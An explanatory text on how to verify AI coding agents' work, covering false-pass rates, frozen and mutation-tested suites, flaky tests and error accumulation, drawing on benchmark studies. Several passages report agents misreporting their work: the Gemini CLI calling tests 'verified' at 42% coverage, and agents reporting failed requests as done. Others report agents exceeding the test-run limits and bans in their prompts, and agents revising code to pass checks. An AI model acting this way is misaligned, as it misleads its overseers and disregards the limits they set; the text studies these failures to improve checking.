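Stroebl and colleagues also found that later passes were less likely to be correct, for the reason shown in the worked example. Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, and the solutions that passed on hard problems came late and were often wrong. The decline was steep for some models and gentle for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The decline may also be gentle on real software. Among Zhang and colleagues' passing patches, between 19% and 36% were wrong at every level of difficulty, while in the worked example the share rises from 2% on easy tasks to 65% on hard ones.

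Very hard tasks need an exceptionally good check. If an agent is right 2% of the time and f is 5%, an answer that passes is only 28% likely to be right. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. Abandoning the hopeless ones and using their attempts on problems of middling difficulty often solves more. Guided by a related model's past results, this approach raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. But the gain depends on false passes being rare compared with correct answers, and an f of 5% almost wiped it out.

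### Adding the stakes

Whether 88% is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let B be the benefit of accepting correct work and C the cost of a false pass, and suppose that rejected work brings neither. Then accepting whatever passes pays only if

psB > (1 − p)fC

A wrong average on a dashboard may do about as much harm as a right one does good. A faulty change to a payment system could cost a hundred times what a correct one saves. With p = 0.6, s = 0.95 and C a hundred times B, the condition becomes 0.57 > 40f, so f must be below about 1.4%. With p = 0.2, f must be below about 0.24%. Even the checking programs in *AgentProofBench*, where f is 3.5%, would not meet either limit.

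A developer would have to see the check reject about 210 independent wrong attempts in a row to be 95% confident that f is below 1.4%. Those attempts should also resemble the mistakes the agent really makes, since obvious errors are easier to catch.

The harm from a false pass also limits how many times the agent should retry. In the table above, second attempts produce 176 correct acceptances and 133 wrong ones, and third attempts produce 63 and 95. If the harm from a false pass equals the benefit of a correct result, the agent should stop after two attempts. If the harm is four times the benefit, it should stop after one, and above 4.75 times, the developer is better off not using the agent.

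Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on their HumanEval programs, with up to 200 attempts and several ratios of cost to benefit. At a ratio of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though they counted attempts as free. In a mathematical model fitted to the same benchmark, the best number at a ratio of 10 was zero for almost every language model. Current models solve such short problems far more often, so those limits are out of date, but the inequality still applies to any work that a current model often gets wrong.

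Which check is better also depends on the stakes. For an agent that is right 60% of the time and gets one attempt, the strict programs in *AgentProofBench* beat the lenient judge once the harm from a false pass exceeds about 1.1 times the benefit of accepting correct work. Below that, the judge is better because it accepts more good work. When there is no second attempt, strictness can greatly reduce the number of tasks solved. Iyengar found that filtering single patches on SWE-bench Verified through a model reviewer cut the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected correct patches.

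### When checks make the same mistakes

A developer who finds f too high might add a second check and require both to pass. If each accepts 20% of wrong work and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only 4%. For the agent with p = 0.6, passing both is worth 97%. If the mistakes on wrong work have a correlation of ρ, then

share of wrong work that both accept = f² + ρf(1 − f)

At ρ = 0.5, f for the two checks together is 12%, and passing both is worth 92%. At ρ = 1, the second check misses everything the first one misses, so f stays at 20%.

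Iyengar's main contribution is to build such correlations into the formula and measure them on public data. Eight model reviewers judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. A majority vote of nine reviews instead of one raised f, the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and s, the rate for right answers, from 93.1% to 95.5%. More votes lower the worth of a pass whenever they raise f by a larger factor than s, as they did here. The loss was tiny, so the extra reviews mostly wasted money. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question.

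Using a different model as the reviewer has limited benefit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not remove their shared blind spot. Using a different model still seems better than having a model review its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though the experiment hid its source.

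Different attempts also tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, solved the average maths problem in Iyengar's data 27% of the time. Ten attempts solved 61% of the problems, compared with the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Adding a second model, Google's Gemma-7B, gained 1.6 percentage points rather than the five expected if the two models failed independently.

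### Where the independence assumption breaks

The retry calculation requires only that attempts at the same task be independent, which is a weaker condition than independence across all tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the difference using models' rough numerical estimates. Repeated estimates were almost uncorrelated once the average error on each question was subtracted. Across questions, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

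*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports something similar for automatic graders of maths answers. One grader's errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so its eight verdicts were also worth about 1.7 independent ones. Xin points out that this could happen because some problems are harder to grade, even if the errors on each problem are independent. The retry formula would then still hold for each problem, but eight passes on one problem would be much weaker evidence than they look.

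Real agents often break the weaker condition too. A model may produce nearly the same program several times, which Iyengar's formula does not cover. An agent that reads the error message and revises its code is not starting over either. Its later attempts may be correct more often, but wrong ones may also pass more often, because the agent is revising the code to pass the check. The p and f from first attempts then no longer apply. If the agent also wrote the test, one misunderstanding can make both the code and the test wrong.

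Rerunning a check on unchanged code can also mislead. A consistent test gives the same result every time, so rerunning it adds no information. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had flaky tests, which can pass and fail on identical code. If a flaky test passes wrong code on 20% of runs, an agent that can run it three times and keep the best result will get a false pass 49% of the time.

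A developer can avoid most of these errors by letting the agent retry and revise as it would in real use, on tasks with known correct results, and then counting how much of the accepted work is wrong.

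## Writing tests that can correct the agent

Many bug reports arrive without a test that shows the bug, so someone, often the agent itself, has to write one before the agent can check its repair. Whether the test helps or misleads the agent depends on where the expected result comes from and who can change the test later.

### From a request to a test

The dashboard project already contained `test_empty`. Suppose it did not, and the agent had only the user's report that the page crashes for shops with no sales. A careful developer would have the work done in this order:

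1. Derive the test from the request. The user complained about a page, so an end-to-end test fits best. It requires the dashboard to load for a shop with no sales. It does not require a 0, because the user never asked for one.
2. Run the test on the unrepaired code. It should fail with the crash that the user reported. If it passes, it cannot detect the bug. If it fails because a package is missing, the failure is no evidence of the bug.
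3. Freeze the test, so that the agent repairing the code cannot edit it.
4. Repair the code until the test passes, and run the project's older tests to catch new damage.
5. Judge the result with hidden tests.

A test can fail before the repair, pass after it and still be wrong. In the original example, the agent first guessed that a shop with no sales sends `None` instead of a list. If the agent had written a test at that point, it would probably have called `average(None)` and expected 0. That test would fail on the original code, because Python cannot add up `None`, and pass after the agent's first edit. The dashboard would still crash, because the patch and the test rest on the same wrong guess.

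Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *EXECCRITIC* that more tests from the agent may not help, because the same blind spot can shape all of them. A test that opens the page as the user did avoids the problem here, because it doesn't depend on a guess about what `average` receives.

### Separate agents for the test and the repair

The EXECCRITIC system gives the two jobs to different agents. The test agent sees the bug report and the unrepaired project, but never a proposed repair. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it and a short form. On the form it states what triggers the bug, what should happen instead, which evidence supports that and which other readings of the report it rejected. Its instructions allow it to require an exact value only where the report, the documentation or an existing test settles that value. Otherwise it should require the weakest visible property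 that the report guarantees and the unrepaired code violates.

The harness then runs the test on a clean copy of the unrepaired code and accepts the test only if it runs properly and fails. A timeout or a missing package counts as neither a pass nor a failure. The test agent gets five attempts, and if none qualifies, the repair agent's first patch goes forward unrevised.

If a test qualifies, the harness freezes it and runs it on the repair agent's first patch. The repair agent sees the output but not the test's code, and it can revise its patch up to five times. The work ends when a patch passes. The repair agent may also submit a failing patch if it concludes that the test is wrong. It needs this option because a wrong test can't be corrected once it is frozen.

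One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. The code had to raise an error if an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only when `real_apps` counted as true. An empty list counts as false in Python, so it got through without an error. The frozen test checked for this error and failed. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

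Tao and colleagues evaluated the system on SWE-bench Verified, mainly using Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, for both roles. They called a test good if it failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the maintainers' fix. A bug counted as solved if the agent's repair passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| Source of the frozen test | Good tests | Solved, untrained repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
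|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | All, by definition | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The repair agent solved 61.2% of bugs without tests but only 57.3% with weak tests from the untrained test agent, so its revisions broke more patches than they fixed. With tests from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, the same repair agent solved 65.3%.

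Training both Qwen agents brought it to 72.6%. The test agent's training rewarded tests that accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. But most of the 11.4-point gain came from the repair agent's better first patches, which reached 68.3% before any frozen test ran. The tests added the other 4.3 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, gained a similar amount on SWE-Bench Verified, going from 81.5% to 85.7% with tests it had generated itself. On SWE-Bench Pro, it gained only 0.7 points, although the benchmark's own tests would have added 11.8. EXECCRITIC writes tests for a single behaviour, but a typical Pro task has three tests for the new behaviour, compared with one in Verified. That probably explains much of the difference, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

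The system also uses more computation. The test agent may take up to 60 turns per bug, and the trained repair agent took 13 more turns on average in the 120 runs where it revised its patch. The agent without tests did not get the same budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone. Keeping the test and repair agents separate stops the repair agent from tailoring the test to its patch, but both can still misread a bug report in the same way, especially when they start from the same model.

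### Tests that agents write on their own initiative

Most coding agents have no such arrangement and decide for themselves when to write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs by six models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of the runs, the prompt only suggested testing edge cases and left the rest to the model.

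| Model | Tasks where it wrote a test file | Tasks solved | Prints per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | Too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |

The models that wrote tests most often did not solve the most tasks. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many tasks as the best model.

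Many of the files also printed values instead of testing them. An assertion such as `assert average([]) == 0` fails automatically when the value is wrong, whereas `print(average([]))` only displays the value and leaves the model to notice a mistake. Five of the models wrote 44,196 such prints and 8,796 assertions. Printing is a reasonable way to explore unfamiliar code, but it does not produce a check that can reject a patch.

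In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 began doing so on 93% of the tasks. It solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, and produced 20% more output. Gemini 3 Pro, also asked to write tests, solved 5 fewer tasks than before. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner were asked not to write tests, and solved 13 and 9 fewer, respectively. Kimi also used about half as much input. None of the four changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant.

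This result doesn't necessarily contradict EXECCRITIC, because the two experiments changed different things. Tao and colleagues varied the quality of the test and had the harness enforce it on the repair agent. Chen and colleagues varied whether the agent created a test file. An agent that obeyed the request could fill the file with print statements or test its own misunderstanding. An agent that wrote no files could still get some feedback by running the project's existing tests and trying things out with short commands.

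Helpful and harmful tests may also have cancelled out. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, although some of these changes would happen if it ran again with the old prompt. The lack of statistical significance also doesn't rule out a real effect. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so it includes an effect as large as the 4.3 points in EXECCRITIC.

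Adding "write tests" to a prompt is therefore unlikely to help much. If a developer wants tests to improve the repairs, the harness should require a test with a real assertion, confirm that it fails on the old code, and keep it unchanged while the agent repairs the code.

### Validity and mutation scores

A developer who has a correct version of a program can use it to measure a test suite's validity, the share of tests that pass on that version. Invalid tests cause false alarms.

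The mutation score measures how well the suite catches errors. To compute it, someone makes many copies of the correct program, called mutants, and plants a different fault in each. The suite kills a mutant if at least one valid test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The share that survives estimates the false-pass rate, provided the planted faults resemble the agent's real mistakes.

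One possible mutant of the repaired `average` averages only the first and last numbers in the list. It passes `test_ordinary`, because [2, 4] has no other numbers, and it passes `test_empty` if it still returns 0 for an empty list. A test on [1, 2, 6] kills it, because the right answer is 3 and the mutant returns 3.5.

Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is easier to measure but much weaker. The two original tests run every line of `average` and still miss the mutant. Low coverage is still a useful warning. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini CLI agent reported that its tests for a Java class were "generated and verified". When asked, the agent said they covered about 42% of the lines.

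*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) compares six coding agents on both scores. Each agent received a detailed written specification for a command-line program and had to write a complete test suite without seeing the program. The benchmark has 165 programs with an average of 74 mutants each, and each mutant violates one requirement.

On average, 88% of the agents' tests were valid. The best suites, from Claude Opus 5, were 96% valid but killed only 55% of the mutants. Suites from GPT-6 Astra killed 50%, and those from the other four agents killed less than 40%. The agents were better at building the programs than at testing them. Given the same specifications, the best of them wrote programs that passed 93% of the reference tests.

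When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program, its validity rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear specifications do not seem to be the cause of its low mutation score. Its suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites and often left out combinations of inputs. For example, a code-search tool had to accept several files at once, and one mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 used two files and caught it.

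Claude Opus 5 missed other faults because its assertions were too loose. For example, one mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell, but the test checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. Adding two other models' test suites to Claude Opus 5's raised the share of mutants killed only from 54% to 59%, so the three models missed many of the same mutants.

The best agent's tests missed 45% of the mutants, but that rate may not apply to ordinary bugs. Egashira and colleagues refined their mutants to break as little as possible, which makes them easy to miss; 73% of them failed exactly one reference test, out of several hundred in a typical suite. But the agents had better specifications than most projects can offer. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documentation.

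Mutants can also show which tests to add. To build their stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then tests that rejected them. In one Django task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A test with a number as the password rejected them.

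### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code, often because it depends on random values, the current time, a slow network or data that another test left behind. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that when a flaky test fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the code has a defect or the test failed by chance.

A flaky test can also get through the procedure for writing tests. It may, by chance, fail on the unrepaired code and then pass on a patch that fixes nothing. The simplest protection is to run a new test several times before freezing it and require the same failure each time. Egashira and colleagues ran every suite three times on the correct program and discarded tests whose results changed. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) describes a team that ran each model-written test five times before showing it to developers.

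A few runs often won't reveal that a test is slightly flaky. A test that fails on 10% of runs will pass five times in a row 59% of the time. It is better to remove the cause, for example by giving the test a fixed date or replacing random numbers with fixed ones. Asking a model to find flaky tests by reading their code is unreliable. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), up to a quarter of the models' answers changed when the researchers repeated the question.

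### Benchmark tests that are too weak or too narrow

The SWE-bench tests are flawed largely because maintainers wrote each one to confirm a particular fix, while the benchmark uses it to grade many different fixes.

Some of these tests are too weak. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the problem. Later studies measured the share of passing patches that were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an estimate of 7.8% for three systems, Yu and colleagues reported 19.8%, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) reported 26.8%.

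The estimates cover different agents, and they probably also rose because researchers searched harder for inputs that expose a mistake. The highest estimate may be too high, because *SWE-Proof* counted a patch as wrong if any new test failed on it and passed on the maintainers' fix. Such a test could also fail a patch over a harmless difference from that fix. Yu and colleagues had this problem when they strengthened their tests. They had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details of the maintainers' fix, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

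Other tests are too narrow and reject correct work. In one Django bug report, a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The hidden test requires the code to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the report. A patch that returned the date as entered, as Django does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models compare tests with the bug reports to find tests like this. On tasks that earlier evidence had sorted into good and bad, the models flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 highest-ranked agents solved, on average, 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones.

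Agents might fail those tasks because the tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran them on 2,186 rejected patches, of which 61% passed. But looser tests also let through some bad patches. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches passed, and several of those they inspected had real gaps. The share of patches rejected by the flagged tests that were correct is therefore probably below 61%, but still large.

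A model that remembers the answer can sometimes pass a test that is too narrow. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release history.

The two kinds of error affect scores in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered the leading agents' scores by 14.6 percentage points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser ones would raise them by 7 to 12 points. An agent's total could therefore be roughly right even if the tests misjudged many of its patches. That may be acceptable for ranking agents, but a developer deciding whether to accept a patch needs the tests to judge that patch correctly.

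Developers can check their own tests for both errors before relying on them. They can run the tests on a few correct solutions that work in different ways, which should all pass, and on a few plausible wrong ones, which should all fail. The dashboard tests should accept a page that shows 0, a dash or "No sales yet" for a shop with no sales. They should reject a patch that stops the crash by showing "No sales yet" to every shop.

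## Running the loop: when to execute, what to report back, when to ask for an outside check

A test helps an agent only if the harness runs it at a useful moment and returns a result the agent can act on. An agent loop's designer has to decide when the agent should run code, what it should see after a failure, and when something other than the agent should judge the work.

### When to run code

Running code takes time, and the output takes up space in the prompt. A project's tests also need an environment with the right version of every package. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured what agents gain from running code. In 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks, they found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2 to 19 across agents and models.

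They then ran an experiment on 200 bugs, half from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted each bug in five modes, for 3,000 attempts in total. In the strictest mode, the prompt forbade running tests or project scripts, and the environment lacked the project's packages. Two modes set budgets of one and three test runs, a fourth only told the agent that runs have a cost, and the last set no limit. The table shows the share of bugs solved.

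| Agent | Bugs from | Forbidden | Budget of one | Budget of three | Told of the cost | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

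Claude Code and Codex solved on average only 1.25 percentage points more bugs with unlimited execution than with execution forbidden, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 600 pairs of attempts across all three agents, the agent solved the bug only with execution in 29 pairs and only without it in 24. The other 547 pairs had the same outcome in both modes.

Without execution, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time. Codex used only 1–13% fewer tokens, because test output made up a small part of its much longer prompts.

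The agents gained little from execution partly because they could usually find the bug by reading. On bugs they solved both with and without execution, Claude Code and Codex edited a correct file in more than 95% of cases in either mode. More than half of their attempts consisted of a single edit.

Their tests also often accepted wrong repairs. Lin and colleagues looked at bugs that an agent failed to solve in either mode, but for which it had tested a patch. Claude Code's own tests passed at least once on 81% of these bugs, and Codex's on all of them. The last run may still have failed, so these figures overstate how often the agents finished with a passing result. OpenCode's tests passed on only 11%, since it seldom got far enough to pass them.

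The experiment is better at ruling out a large benefit than a small one. Claude Code ignored the ban often enough to get about 0.4 usable test results per bug. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands and reran the Verified bugs, Claude Code solved 63% instead of 67%. With only 100 bugs in each comparison, the experiment could miss a real four-point gap.

The bugs may also have been unusually easy to fix without running anything. They come from popular projects that had published the fixes, and OpenAI's audit found that GPT-5.2, the model used in Codex here, could recall a detail from Django's release history. Lin and colleagues reply that the two modes seldom produced identical patches, and that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared. But a model can learn how a fix works without memorizing its exact wording, and the fixes were public before anyone chose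 them for the benchmark.

Most of the repairs were short, too. Of the 100 Verified bugs, 62 needed a change in one place, and 13 needed changes in four or more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. Lin and colleagues expect execution to help more with work on speed or security.

Numerical code is another likely exception, because a wrong program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The chance that Claude Opus 5 was correct on all three of three attempts was 65.9% when it wrote its code in a single pass, and 77.1% when it could run and revise the code in a loop. Gains varied between models, and some results got worse. The loop added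 execution and revision together, so it is unclear how much execution contributed.

Agents can also prepare for a run by tracing the code in text. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeskCheck, an agent that does this at every stage and writes its tests afterwards. On 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, it improved the share solved by 6.3% to 10.5% over a minimal agent using the same models, at an average extra cost of 14 cents per task.

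In one of these tasks, a function had to raise an error when it ran in a program's main process. The minimal agent tried for 14 steps to set up a test with a second process, failed, and submitted an untested patch that passed two of the five hidden tests. DeskCheck wrote the same first patch, traced it and found that the error would not occur where the task required it. It then corrected the patch, and the new version passed all five tests.

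For a short repair, a sensible default is to read and trace the code, then run the relevant tests before submitting. Running the code earlier is worthwhile when it can answer a question that reading can't. In the dashboard example, reading the code shows that `average` fails on an empty list, but it may not show whether a shop with no sales sends an empty list or `None`. Loading the page once would settle that.

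### What to report after a failure

After a failed check, the harness can return anything from the single word "failed" to a full error report with suggestions. Early research on self-repair indicated that the quality of the diagnosis matters. According to Hamdi and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Olausson and colleagues found that models often gained little from repairing their own code once the compute used for repairs was counted. Repairs succeeded more often when the feedback came from a stronger model or a human programmer.

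An experiment with text-adventure games tested which parts of an error message help a model. The harness checked each proposed move and allowed at most four calls to the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 of 50 games with the game's raw error messages, and 36 when the message gave the location of the failure, the value observed there and the alternatives the game would accept. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, improved from 8 wins to 29. The location and observed value alone helped little, so most of the gain came from the list of alternatives. Whether the information was written as prose or structured data made almost no difference.

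A list of legal alternatives can reveal much of the answer. If a game allows only three moves, even a program that picks one at random will often choose well. The list reveals less when many options are legal but few are good, as in chess. *AutoHarness* reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in one chess competition. A harness that blocks illegal moves prevents those losses, but the model still has to find a good move.

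Programming has similar cases. A compiler can list the available functions when an agent calls one that does not exist, and a service that rejects a date can state which formats it accepts. The agent could look up this information itself, and the harness will also have it on the next job.

A harness can report a test's expected output only if someone has already worked out the answer. An agent that reads "expected 0" can also pass the test by returning 0 in just that case. For the dashboard, a better message would be "The page crashed for a shop with no sales because `average` received an empty list", which identifies the fault without specifying what the page should show.

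Naming the failing tests helps an agent repair its mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) told agents that outside verification had failed on requests they had wrongly reported as finished. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, each repaired about 30% of these mistakes in one round. When the message also named the failing tests, without showing their code, they repaired 46–47%.

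The difference was larger when the agent made the repair in a new conversation, with no memory of writing the code. Claude Opus 5.5 then repaired 17% of its mistakes after the bare message and 45% when it knew the names. But the more informative message also led it to change more code, and it broke working code in 12% of rounds, compared with 7% after the bare message.

### When to stop retrying

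Giving an agent more attempts is a poor substitute for giving it a better message. Cuadron and Gupta also repeated the bare message after each failed repair, for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired 30% of its mistakes after one round, 48% after four and 54% after eight. The second round fixed 12% of the remaining mistakes, and the eighth fixed only 2%.

Mistakes that GPT-5.6 Sol never repaired also took more calls to the model, a median of 78 compared with 16.5 for those it eventually repaired. A limit of three or four repair rounds would keep most of the benefit. After that, the harness should change something, for example by adding information to the message, trying another model or asking a person. These figures come from a check with reliable hidden tests. With a weaker check, further retries can add more wrong acceptances than right ones.

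A test run that ends in an environment error, such as a missing package, should not count as a failed repair. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, between 15% and 34% of the test runs that Claude Code and Codex made after their first edit ended this way. The harness should report these errors separately and fix the environment before the agent continues.

The harness also has to enforce the limit on test runs. When the prompt allowed only one run, Claude Code started more than six per bug on average, and OpenCode started 11 to 13, about as many as with no limit.

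OpenCode solved the most bugs with a budget of one run, but it did not keep to that budget, and it used at least as many tokens as it did without a limit. This casts doubt on Lin and colleagues' suggestion that a single well-chosen run suits a weak model because more test output would crowd its prompt. The wording of the prompt, or chance, could explain the improvement just as well.

### How unnoticed mistakes accumulate

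An agent's mistakes do more harm when later work depends on them. Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench to measure this. It contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, derived from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade every request, but the agent never learns the result and receives the next request even if it failed. A failure is a silent miss if the agent reported the request as done.

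Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models in the same simple harness. They counted a chain as complete if the final code passed all its hidden tests, even if something had failed along the way. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, and 39% without any failure. In a smaller comparison, three other harnesses did no better.

The table shows each model's first-attempt results. The last column comes from a separate run. In that run, the agent received one "verification failed" message and one chance to repair its work after each failure, except on the last request.

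| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains with no failure | Chains completed | Chains completed with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 55.7% | 66.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 51.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 36.4% | 51.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 36.1% | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 38.6% | 51.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 36.4% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
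| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 38.2% | 46.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 32.5% | 45.7% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 32.9% | 45.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 27.5% | 38.2% | 44.6% |

The same agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. Within chains they completed 66–84%, partly because a request counts as incomplete if a test from an earlier request is still failing, even when the agent has done the new work correctly. Only 8.6% of the requests in the chains had a new failure, while another 18.3% had only failures left over from earlier requests.

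Small error rates can still spoil most long chains. If each request has the same chance m of a first failure, then

share of chains with no failure after n requests = (1 − m)ⁿ

If an agent fails on 4% of requests (m = 4%), only 44% of 20-request chains (n = 20) stay clean. The ten models had first failures on roughly 3–6% of requests, and this formula predicted each model's share of clean chains to within three percentage points. To keep 95% of 20-request chains clean, an agent could fail on only about one request in 390.

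The formula covers only the first failure. Agents introduced a failure on 6.6% of requests when the code was clean and on 15.8% when it already contained one.

Some of that difference arises because difficult requests tend to come together. To separate this from the effect of a model's own unrepaired mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on the developers' correct code. GPT-6 Astra failed 13.5% of them, compared with 28.5% on code that contained its own unrepaired mistake. Kimi K3 failed 5.6% and 25.0%, respectively. Claude Fable 5 showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

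When earlier work had passed its hidden tests, every model did nearly as well on agent-written code as on the developers' code. The average difference was one percentage point, so agent-written code was not in itself the problem. But agents seldom repaired old mistakes on their own, and only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again later.

In 44% of the first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before, and in most of these cases it was a feature the agent had added itself. In one chain, based on a library for command-line programs, GPT-5.6 Sol added three labels that programmers can place above a function, two of which also had to work alone. The next request was to make the labels work together. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the labels were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. Its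 redesign passed the new hidden test and all 41 of the project's own tests for that part of the code, but failed two hidden tests from the previous request because the labels no longer worked alone.

The agent could not see those two tests, though a real team would normally keep them in the project. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for completed requests visible, the success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on later requests rose by 4–5 percentage points. Keeping such tests is an easy safeguard, and without it the benchmark is harder than well-run development.

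The benchmark has other limits. Half the projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code at the start. Models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and no human reviewed the requests. A second model investigated suspicious failures and attributed 17% of all failures (795 of 4,787) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The agents' true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than reported.

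### Why the agent's own checks add so little

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Yet 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. A passing run therefore multiplied the odds that the work was correct by only about 1.04, compared with 4.75 in the earlier worked example.

The test runs may still have been useful. An agent usually fixes the mistakes its tests reveal before it submits, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones its tests cannot detect.

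Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 finite-element runs in which the agent submitted wrong code. In 73% of them, the agent's tests covered too little, and in 70% it relied on general consistency checks. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code. When one agent wrote the code and another wrote the tests, the chance that all three attempts were correct rose from 77.1% to 88.8%. The trial was exploratory, but its result is consistent with EXECCRITIC, where the repair agent improved when a stronger model wrote its tests.

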